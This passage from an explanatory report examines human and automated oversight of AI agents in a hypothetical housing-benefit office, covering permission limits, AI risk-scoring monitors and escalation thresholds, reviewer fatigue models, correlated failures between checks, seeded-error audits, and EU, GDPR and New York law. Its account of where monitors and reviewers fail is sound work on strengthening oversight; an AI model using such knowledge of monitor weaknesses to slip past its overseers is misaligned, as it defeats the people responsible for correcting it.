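A reviewer also needs to be able to consider information the system doesn't have. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late. A reviewer might quickly notice that he had been at the dentist. If reviewers can't take such facts into account, AP warns, the decision may still count as solely automated under the law. AP adds that reviewers shouldn't ask for extra information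 too freely, because the request can itself burden the person concerned.

Standing permission rules don't need anyone present to apply them. The office decides once that the agent may read income records but not change them, and software applies the limit every time. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires and, for routine work, a written procedure. An agent may fail to follow a rule against writing to landlords without consent if the rule is only a sentence in its instructions. Blocking its access to the outgoing mail system until an applicant has consented prevents it from breaking the rule by misreading that sentence. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, count this kind of restriction, applied outside the language model, among the compliance challenges particular to agents. Permission rules fail when the harm comes from something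 the agent is allowed to do, such as answering a student's question about whether she can claim.

An automated reviewer is separate software that checks the agent's work and escalates doubtful cases. It can be as simple as an alert after several failed attempts to open a record, or as complex as another AI model that gives each draft a risk score. Someone then has to choose the score above which a person reviews the case.

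The threshold for escalation is hard to choose. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a scorer of this kind on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. To avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than this. Still, the threshold partly reflects how much risk the office will accept, so a manager should set it and be able to defend it, rather than leave it to whoever installs the software.

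Live monitoring is for faults that affect many cases at once. Suppose that after a software update the agent starts reading annual income as monthly income. Refusals triple by noon, and a technician watching the totals can pause the agent before the letters go out, provided she has permission. If she has to find a manager first, that may take the afternoon. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem.

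For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the same checklist calls for independent oversight by more than one person, a documented way to settle disagreements, and a record of how often the reviewers disagree. The benefit office could make the reviews independent fairly easily by hiding the first caseworker's verdict from the second. If the two never disagree in a year, either the cases are very easy or one caseworker is copying the other.

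The second reader can also assess something different from the first. In an example from AP, a delivery company's algorithm uses a customer's rating to assess whether a complaint about a courier deserves investigation, while a person judges whether the complaint is specific and serious. Both start from the original complaint, and the company decides only after both have finished.

### Audits and appeals

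An audit of past decisions can find errors that every earlier check missed, but only if the sample includes cases where the caseworker agreed with the agent. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 refusals, and caseworkers override 50 and sign the rest. An auditor who reads only the 50 will find out whether the overrides were right, but she will miss any errors in the 950 signed refusals. If 40 of those were wrong, a random tenth of them would contain about four of the errors.

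The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and calls for sampling both positive and negative outcomes. The benefit office would therefore audit automatic approvals too, since an overpayment can leave a tenant with a debt. But a fixed percentage can easily miss rare errors. If one in 200 signed refusals is wrong, a random sample of 95 has about a 62% chance of containing none of the wrong ones. The office could sample a larger share of cases where an error would do the most harm, such as refusals to people with rent arrears, and also keep a random sample to catch unexpected problems.

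An appeal lets the applicant supply information missing from the files, such as the fact that her December pay was unusual. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that affected people need their own channels for being notified, contesting what happened and obtaining a remedy. The lodger needs a letter telling her that the agent looked up her wages. The student who gave up after a chat has no decision to appeal, so she needs a way to complain about the conversation.

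The number of appeals is a poor measure of how often the system goes wrong, because people who are ill, or who trust an official letter, may never appeal. Successful appeals are more useful if the office uses them to correct the agent, since otherwise each tenant with holiday pay has to appeal against the same mistake.

### Teams, boards and outside auditors

An organisation needs someone to notice when the same argument keeps coming back. An internal oversight team can do this by comparing appeals, audits and monitoring data, and it can also find out whether the other checks work. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting them to management. A target for overrides would be a mistake, because caseworkers could meet it by overturning correct decisions. The checklist also calls for reviewing the oversight procedure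 whenever the system changes, because an update can make overseers' training obsolete.

The oversight team's weakness is its place in the organisation. If the manager who promised savings from the agent also sets the team's budget, the team will find it hard to recommend switching the agent off. It helps if the team can report directly to a board committee.

In IMDA's scheme, board members and senior executives set the goals for using agents, define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, and establish how problems reach them. A committee can do this only if it can say no and receives information that managers haven't filtered. The power to say no was missing in 2020, when Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory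 group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Outsiders can also have too little access. EDPS reports that when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An outside auditor of the benefit office should be able to draw her own sample of files and talk to caseworkers without their managers present. EDPS's checklist calls for third-party audits to cover the operators' role as well as the software. The office also needs its supplier's cooperation. IMDA recommends checking, before signing a contract, whether the product logs what the agent does with its tools. If it doesn't, IMDA recommends looking for another supplier or giving the agent less to do.

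### When several agents work together

The benefit office has had one agent so far, but it might well replace that agent with three: an intake agent that talks to applicants, an income agent that calculates earnings, and a drafting agent that writes decisions. IMDA describes three common ways to organise such a group. The agents can work in sequence, a supervising agent can coordinate the others, or all the agents can work at once and hand tasks to each other.

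In each case, one agent can base its work on another's mistake. IMDA's example is a made-up stock figure that leads other agents to order too much or too little. In the benefit office, the drafting agent would receive the mistaken figure of "£2,100 a month" from the income agent and write a logical refusal based on it. The letter would pass a check on whether it follows from the figures.

To trace such an error, the office needs to know which agent did what. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where accountability requires it, tying that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The records should also include the capacity in which an agent acted, such as on its own or on behalf of a particular person. If all three agents log in as "benefits system", the office can't tell from the log which of them supplied the £2,100.

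The office also needs a record of delegation. A useful entry would list the person or agent that assigned the task, the agent that received it, the permissions granted, the claim and the time. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The same rule makes sense between agents, so an intake agent that can't change a tenant's bank details shouldn't be able to get the drafting agent to do it.

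Current technology makes this difficult. IMDA notes that existing authorisation systems usually have fixed permissions and work poorly with agents that serve several users or start other agents. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent are technical standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other. Zhu and Cai find that these standards help systems work together but do not establish that a delegation is trustworthy, so an agent can still send a correctly formatted request without the authority to make it.

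The law has a similar gap. Nannini and colleagues write that agents delegating to other agents create recursive chains of accountability, which the draft European standards of January 2026 did not cover. They advise providers to start with an inventory of all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Singapore updated its framework in May 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version includes case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

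The office also needs to decide who must act when something goes wrong between two agents, because identities and records don't establish this. If one manager owns the income agent and another the drafting agent, each can show that her own agent worked as intended. The office should therefore make one person responsible for the whole chain, with authority to stop all of it. Her responsibility doesn't extend to agents outside the office. When an applicant's own assistant submits a form, the office can record which assistant it was and for whom it claimed to act, but must still check the form against documents, however confident the message sounds.

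### Designing the overseer's job

Most of these arrangements depend on people doing the work well for months. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops held to find out what such people need. The twelve participants, psychologists and computer scientists who had graded student work before, had twenty minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer.

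Most participants began by regrading every test and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have enough time and that this saved no work. Some felt bored or useless. They preferred looking for cases where their attention could make a difference, such as students who would fail because of an AI error. One participant checked the tests with full marks because that seemed efficient, then felt bad about taking points away from people.

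A caseworker in a benefit office may be happier to overturn a wrongful refusal than to stop a wrongful payment, and she will probably find more of whichever error she prefers to correct. The office should tell her which errors to look for and how serious each one is.

When the participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, to avoid slipping back into grading. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. These ideas would suit the benefit office's auditors, who look for patterns, but not the caseworker at the approval gate, who has to decide every refusal.

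The study derives twelve considerations from the workshops and from research on job design, and groups them under five qualities of good work. Work should be stimulating, give people mastery and autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. These can conflict. For example, a counter showing how many tests an overseer has left unread gives her feedback, but it may push her back into reading them all. Participants liked the idea of a friendly AI colleague, and one group drew a penguin that danced at good answers, but the study warns that a humanlike system may bias the person overseeing it. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so they are more useful for generating ideas than for proving that those ideas work.

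The EDPS checklist is more specific about workload. It includes a maximum quota per shift, no other duties during oversight, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It also has operators rotate between tasks so that the work doesn't become automatic, and occasionally decide cases without the system, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about operators getting out of practice.

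The checklist calls for a job description stating that the overseer has the authority to override the system. This authority is necessary but easy to undermine. AP gives the hypothetical example of an insurance intermediary who instructs reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A director who mentions at every meeting how much the agent has saved could have much the same effect without instructing anyone.

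Without feedback on how their decisions turned out, caseworkers can judge their work only by its speed. This feedback is easy to neglect because the results arrive late and go to someone else. If a tenant wins an appeal, the organisation should tell the caseworker who signed the refusal and explain why the appeal succeeded. It should also tell caseworkers when their overrides turned out to be right.

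People who override the system also need protection. EDPS notes that overseers may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it if the system later proves right. The office can promise not to penalise a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong, and keep individual override counts out of pay reviews. It can also give caseworkers a way to reach the internal oversight team without going through their team leader. When something goes wrong, EDPS calls in its checklist for analysing the root causes instead of looking for someone to blame. Caseworkers will trust these protections more readily after they have seen a colleague stop the agent without losing her job.

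### How much one reviewer can check

It might seem safest to escalate everything. Turan shows with a simple model why this could backfire. In the model, a reviewer's reliability r is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when it reaches her. It depends on her load, meaning how many cases she has reviewed so far, and on her capacity C, the number she can review before she tires:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

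With C = 50, she is perfectly reliable for the first 50 reviews, and then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further one. At the 80th review she is 30 over capacity, so her reliability is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. From the 90th onwards it stays at 0.2.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day and 10 of them are harmful, spread evenly through the queue. If the office escalates all 100 to a human reviewer, the reviewer's average reliability is about 0.76, and about 2.4 harmful actions get through. Now suppose an automated reviewer passes the 40 safest-looking actions, one of which is harmful, and the human reviewer checks the other 60 with an average reliability of about 0.98. About 1.2 harmful actions then get through in total, half as many as before.

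The improvement depends on how many harmful actions the automated reviewer catches. If the 40 actions it let pass included 3 of the 10 harmful ones, about 3.1 harmful actions would get through, and the office would have done better to escalate everything.

Turan ran the model on the 125 coding actions. With a capacity of 50, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the system escalated 72% of all actions. At that rate, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the system escalated every action. With a capacity of 10, the best rate was 64%, at which 56% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 69% when the system escalated every action.

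This is a simulation by a single author, who assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. Because the model assumes that reviewers tire this steeply, its finding that too much escalation does harm is unsurprising. The exact percentages mean little for a benefit office, where a hard file might tire someone more than ten easy ones. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is optimistic.

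The model also does not show that escalating less is the only remedy. Two reviewers with 50 cases each would stay within their capacity and stop everything. The objection to hiring more people is cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by an officer of a technology vendor, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and covers a single case, but it helps to explain why managers are tempted to give one reviewer the work of two. The letter sensibly proposes that the bank should be able to name the risk each checkpoint controls.

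### Why two layers may be worth less than they seem

Offices often add a second check because the first misses some errors. If each check misses 30% of errors and the misses are independent, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both.

They are seldom fully independent, as with the two caseworkers who used the same screen. If m is the share that each layer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

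m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each of two layers misses 30% of errors (m = 0.3) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both layers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%, of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, 195 get through, compared with 90 if the misses were independent. The second layer still catches 70% of all errors when tested alone, but only 35% of those the first layer missed.

So a weaker check can be the better addition. One that misses half of all errors, independently of the first check, would reduce the share that gets past both to 15%. For the benefit office, a plain calculator that adds up the payslips might be more useful than a second AI model that reads the same summary. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents, and two agents built on the same model seem especially likely to fail together.

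The correlation is hard to guess. To estimate it, the office has to test both layers on the same errors, keep each layer's answers hidden from the other, and count how often both miss the same error.

### Measuring oversight with seeded errors

The oversight team can seed known errors among real cases and count how many the caseworkers catch. The EDPS's checklist recommends running such exercises regularly and recording accuracy and speed, provided that the exercises don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The benefit office should therefore use invented applicants, or intercept every seeded letter before it goes out.

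Suppose the team seeds 60 errors and the caseworkers catch 45, a detection rate of 75%. With only 60 errors, chance plays a large part in the result. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60)

which gives roughly 64 to 86%. If next quarter's figure is 70%, the team can't conclude that the caseworkers have got worse. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many seeded errors.

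An organisation can also use the detection rate to estimate roughly how many real errors caseworkers miss. If they caught 30 real errors last month and catch 75% of all errors, there were about 40 in total and they missed about 10. Based on the ends of the interval, the number missed could be between about 5 and 17.

Seeding errors works only if real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones, and they may well be harder, because the team can only plant mistakes it has thought of. Caseworkers may also learn to recognise the fakes, or pay more attention in a week when they expect a test. The team can widen the range of mistakes by copying errors from successful appeals, and make tests harder to anticipate by seeding a few cases every week instead of holding a test day.

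The average may hide a serious weakness. If the caseworkers caught 28 of 30 arithmetic mistakes but only 17 of 30 mistakes involving one-off pay, they would score 75% overall while missing nearly half of the errors that lead to people losing their homes. The team should also include difficult but correct drafts, to measure how often caseworkers overturn correct decisions.

### A full arrangement for the benefit office

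The office could combine these parts as follows. The director names the head of housing benefit as owner of the whole chain of agents. Before launch, her staff list what each agent can do, which data and systems it uses and whom it affects. They then write the standing rules. The agents may request documents and read income records, but software stops them from changing bank details, sending a refusal or contacting a landlord without the applicant's consent. Every agent has its own identity, and the log records each task one agent passes to another.

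A simple program, separate from the agents, recalculates income from the payslips. It escalates any claim where its result differs from the income agent's, or where last month's pay is more than a fifth above or below the previous month's.

Every refusal still goes to a caseworker, who sees the documents and enters her own income figure before she opens the agent's draft. At twelve minutes per file, ninety refusals a day take eighteen hours, so the office needs three caseworkers for six hours each, where it previously had one. Each reviews at most thirty files a day. If a family with children could lose its home, a second caseworker reads the file without seeing the first one's verdict, and the team leader settles any disagreement.

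Technical staff watch the totals during the day, and they and the caseworkers can pause the agents. Each month an auditor reads a tenth of the approvals, a tenth of the refusals, and a sample of conversations that ended without a claim. That last sample is the office's best chance of finding the student who gave up after receiving wrong advice. She can also complain about the conversation if she learns that she was eligible.

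Refusal letters explain how to appeal and name a person who can answer questions. Someone who had no part in the original decision hears the appeal, within days if the tenant faces eviction. The office also writes to lodgers when it has used their wage figures in a decision, so they can correct a wrong figure.

A small oversight team plants deliberate errors every week and passes on the lessons from appeals. It can suspend automatic approvals on its own authority, and it reports to the board committee as well as to the director. The committee meets quarterly and must approve any new powers for the agents. Once a year an outside auditor draws her own sample, speaks to caseworkers in private and sends her full report to the ombudsman.

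A smaller office couldn't afford all of this, but it could share an oversight team with neighbouring offices and do without the second reader for most cases. Cutting the caseworkers' time would be riskier, because the later checks can seldom undo an eviction.

Even the full arrangement would let some errors through. Suppose the agents draft ten wrong refusals a day, and the recalculation and the caseworkers each miss 30% of them. By the earlier calculation, between one and two wrong letters would go out every day, depending on how often both checks miss the same errors. That would affect about twenty to forty households a month.

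Adding more layers of oversight would be the wrong response to this. The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until its operators have dealt with the risks. The board committee should decide before launch how many wrong drafts it will tolerate. If the monthly audit finds more than that, the agents go back to collecting documents, and caseworkers write the refusals themselves until someone fixes the fault.

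## What laws and policies require, and whether it is carried out

The benefit office can't choose freely among these arrangements. Many governments have laws or official guidance that require a person to take part when an algorithm helps make an important decision about someone. Finding out whether organisations follow these rules takes inspections and audits, which are much rarer than the rules themselves.

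### Forty-one policies on government algorithms

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents to find out what policymakers ask of human overseers. He searched for recent laws and bills and read academic papers and news stories about AI regulation. Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial uses of risk scores in the United States. Criminal courts use these scores to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Green then sorted the documents by the main principle each one applied to human oversight.

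| Approach | Documents | What the policy asks for | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes part, or reviews the decision afterwards on request | A token signature gets round the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person can depart from the algorithm's advice | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The person can disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice |

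The sample wasn't random, and all ten documents on risk scores fall in the second row, so the proportions are weak evidence about laws worldwide. The sorting is more useful, because Green used it to compare each demand with research on what people can do.

His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He relies largely on experiments in which people follow bad advice and reject good advice. The weakest policies, though, have flaws that are clear with little or no experimental evidence. Several laws let a person request human review after an automated decision, but she has to know about this right, and the harm may already have happened by the time anyone reviews her case.

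The second objection is that requiring oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, even though the court knew of concerns about errors and bias. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

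Oversight can also shift blame onto the people responsible for it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better work, but they hadn't decided to buy the system. Their position was much like what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

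Green thinks this second objection would hold even if overseers were reliable. Suppose a city uses facial recognition to track people who attend protests. A careful reviewer who removes every false match would make the surveillance more accurate, and critics would find it harder to argue that the city shouldn't do it at all.

### Justify the tool first

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify a high-stakes algorithm and then get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human reviewer.

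Under Green's scheme, the agency first asks whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green says some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned outright. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. In the benefit office, working out whether a tenant's income is over the limit mostly means applying rules. If tests show that the agent does this accurately, the scheme would let it decide most cases with a person supervising. Green warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. Deciding whether a tenant in arrears deserves an emergency payment takes judgement, so people should make that decision by default, even if the algorithm is trustworthy, unless research shows that it helps them.

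If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must then show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public to find the obvious problems, followed by experiments with the staff who would do the job. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring how staff and the algorithm work together after launch. When Green wrote, none of the policies he had found required such tests before deployment.

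Finally, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests adapting the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and has to respond to them.

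### Replies to Green

The most practical objection is that all this takes time and money, and Green doesn't estimate how much. Two rounds of experiments and a public consultation could easily take a year, and the old process, which also makes mistakes, would continue in the meantime. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants.

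Some invented figures show what the delay might cost. Suppose a benefit office decides 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 5% of them. A good agent would cut this to 3%, and a bad one would raise it to 8%. If the agent is good, a year's delay causes 200 wrong refusals that the office could have avoided. If it is bad and the review always stops it, the review prevents 300 wrong refusals for each year the agent would otherwise have stayed in use. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed agent is bad and *T* the number of years a bad one would last. The review prevents more wrong refusals than it causes when

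300 × T × p > 200 × (1 − p)

If the office would notice a bad agent and withdraw it within a year, the review is worth the delay only when *p* is above 40%. If a bad agent would stay in use for three years, the threshold falls to about 18%. So the case for Green's procedure is strongest where agencies are slow to notice or admit failure. This calculation leaves out the cost of the review, which a small office might have to share with others.

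A provider may update the model behind an agent several times a year, so an approval that took a year to get could soon describe a system that no longer exists. The elected body could approve a range of permitted changes and require a new review for any change outside it, but somebody would have to check that each update stayed within the range.

Public approval also measures something different from the experiments. A council might approve an inaccurate fraud detector because voters dislike benefit claimants. Green acknowledges that getting robust public participation is an unsolved problem, and his red lines would presumably rule out some of the worst cases.

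Another reply is that the evidence on overseers is less bleak than Green's first objection suggests. He mentions a study in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. He says it is an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust" that lawmakers should expect overseers to be fallible and design institutions accordingly, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone holds the role.

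Green also uses "human oversight" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism applies directly to the caseworker who signs refusals, but much less to an auditor who samples old files or a technician who can pause the agent. The fairest reading seems to be that a law should not accept oversight of individual decisions without evidence that it works.

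### What counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act reserves its main oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The housing-benefit agent very probably falls under Annex III.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so having a caseworker sign every refusal would not change its classification. The EU AI Act lets providers exempt some systems that do minor work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the way people take part may help to prove that the work is minor. But a provider can't get the exemption just by adding a human sign-off, and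 a system that profiles people can't be exempted.

The draft guidelines would also stop a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into pieces. If the benefit office used the three agents described earlier, the provider couldn't claim an exemption for the income agent by calling it a mere calculator. The three agents together influence who gets help with the rent, so they would count as one high-risk system. A component could still qualify for exemption if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. A tool that only books appointments might qualify.

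The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments over the summer. The draft's examples may change before the Commission adopts a final version.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the Act is addressed mainly to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For the benefit office's agent, the provider could build a pause button and tell the office to have someone ready to press it.

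The article also lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the European Commission's edition, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

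An inspector could check most of these requirements, for example by pressing the stop button to see what happens. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the requirement for awareness of automation bias would be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers, when the deployer controls much of the setting in which the bias arises. A provider could make the caseworker aware of automation bias by adding a warning to every screen of her software, but she would still have five minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself instead of requiring only awareness.

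The two-person check described earlier, for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features, does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a wide exception, since police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems.

AI agents fit awkwardly into this scheme. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define agents and regulates them like any other AI system. They also report that by early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider would struggle to explain such an agent's limits to a caseworker because those limits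 would keep changing.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. Its second paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. Authority is part of causal power, and competence and training contribute to epistemic access. "Support" could include enough staff and time, which would help with self-control. Only the condition of fitting intentions has no obvious counterpart.

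How much is "necessary" depends on the case, and the article sets no maximum number of files or minimum time per file. It also lets deployers decide how to organise their staff when carrying out the measures the provider specified. A benefit office with one caseworker for ninety refusals a day would probably fall short on support, but a regulator would have to argue that it did.

Other duties are easier to check:

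- The deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
- It must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them.
- A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

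The six-month minimum in Article 26 may be too short for a benefit office. A tenant who loses her home in January and finds an adviser in September could find that the office has already deleted the log of the agent's income calculation. Article 26 allows the office to keep the logs until the time limit for appeals has passed, subject to data-protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody can measure compliance with Articles 14 and 26, because no organisation has to comply.

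### A technical standard for oversight

Companies usually show that they meet EU product rules by following technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard as supporting the AI Act, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. So the committee of engineers and other specialists that writes the standard will have a large say in what "effectively oversee" means in practice.

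Human oversight was originally going to share a standard with logging and transparency, and Nannini and colleagues still described it that way in April 2026. It now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, while *prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards committee CEN, now covers logging. DIN, the German standards body, published the new draft in August as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and set the public enquiry to end on 7 October 2026.

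The draft's headings cover several problems that Article 14 does not address, including how quickly a person must react, overload, and what to do when nobody can technically intervene in real time. The draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A test could help the benefit office much more than an on-screen warning, provided that it uses working caseworkers with a normal number of files.

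That proviso may be hard to meet through this standard. DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means providers. A provider can test its agent with volunteers under quiet conditions, but it can't easily predict that the office using it will later halve the number of caseworkers.

### When a human decision is only formal

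The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has regulated automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and all three require safeguards. If a decision rests on a contract or consent, for example, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

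Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". European data-protection authorities responded with guidance that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful rather than a token gesture. According to Green, the British regulator also warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

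The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related evasion in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated their credit score, but it gave only a general description and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it supplied the score and the lender decided how to use it.

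The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender were treated as making the decision, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency that could explain it would not have to.

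The judgment matters for oversight because the Court considered how much the decision depends on the machine, not only who formally makes it. By similar reasoning, a court might treat the benefit agent's drafts as the real decisions if caseworkers sign nearly all of them. But the Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be or set a test for a good reviewer.

How often reviewers disagree with the system is a poor test of whether they are really reviewing its decisions. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but he thinks an agency should repair or withdraw an algorithm that people must regularly override. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a conscientious caseworker will agree with it almost as often as a colleague who never opens a file. An authority would learn more by checking whether the caseworker saw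 the payslips, how long she spent on them and what happened when she disagreed.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to see what happened after a law on automated decisions came into effect. Since July 2023, when the city began enforcing it, employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about a tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

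The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, although it might face a discrimination claim under another one. The audit tests only the tool, not whether the recruiter who reads its rankings corrects the bias or adds to it.

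The city's rules cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore does not apply to an employer who says that recruiters merely take the score into account. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, a hiring tool would still be classed as high-risk even if a recruiter were involved.

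In 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study of the law's first months. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them because their recruiters were involved. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance". The figures are also from the law's early days, and employers may have changed their practices since.

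The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and had received two about automated hiring tools in about two years. When the auditors phoned the city's information line with test complaints, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

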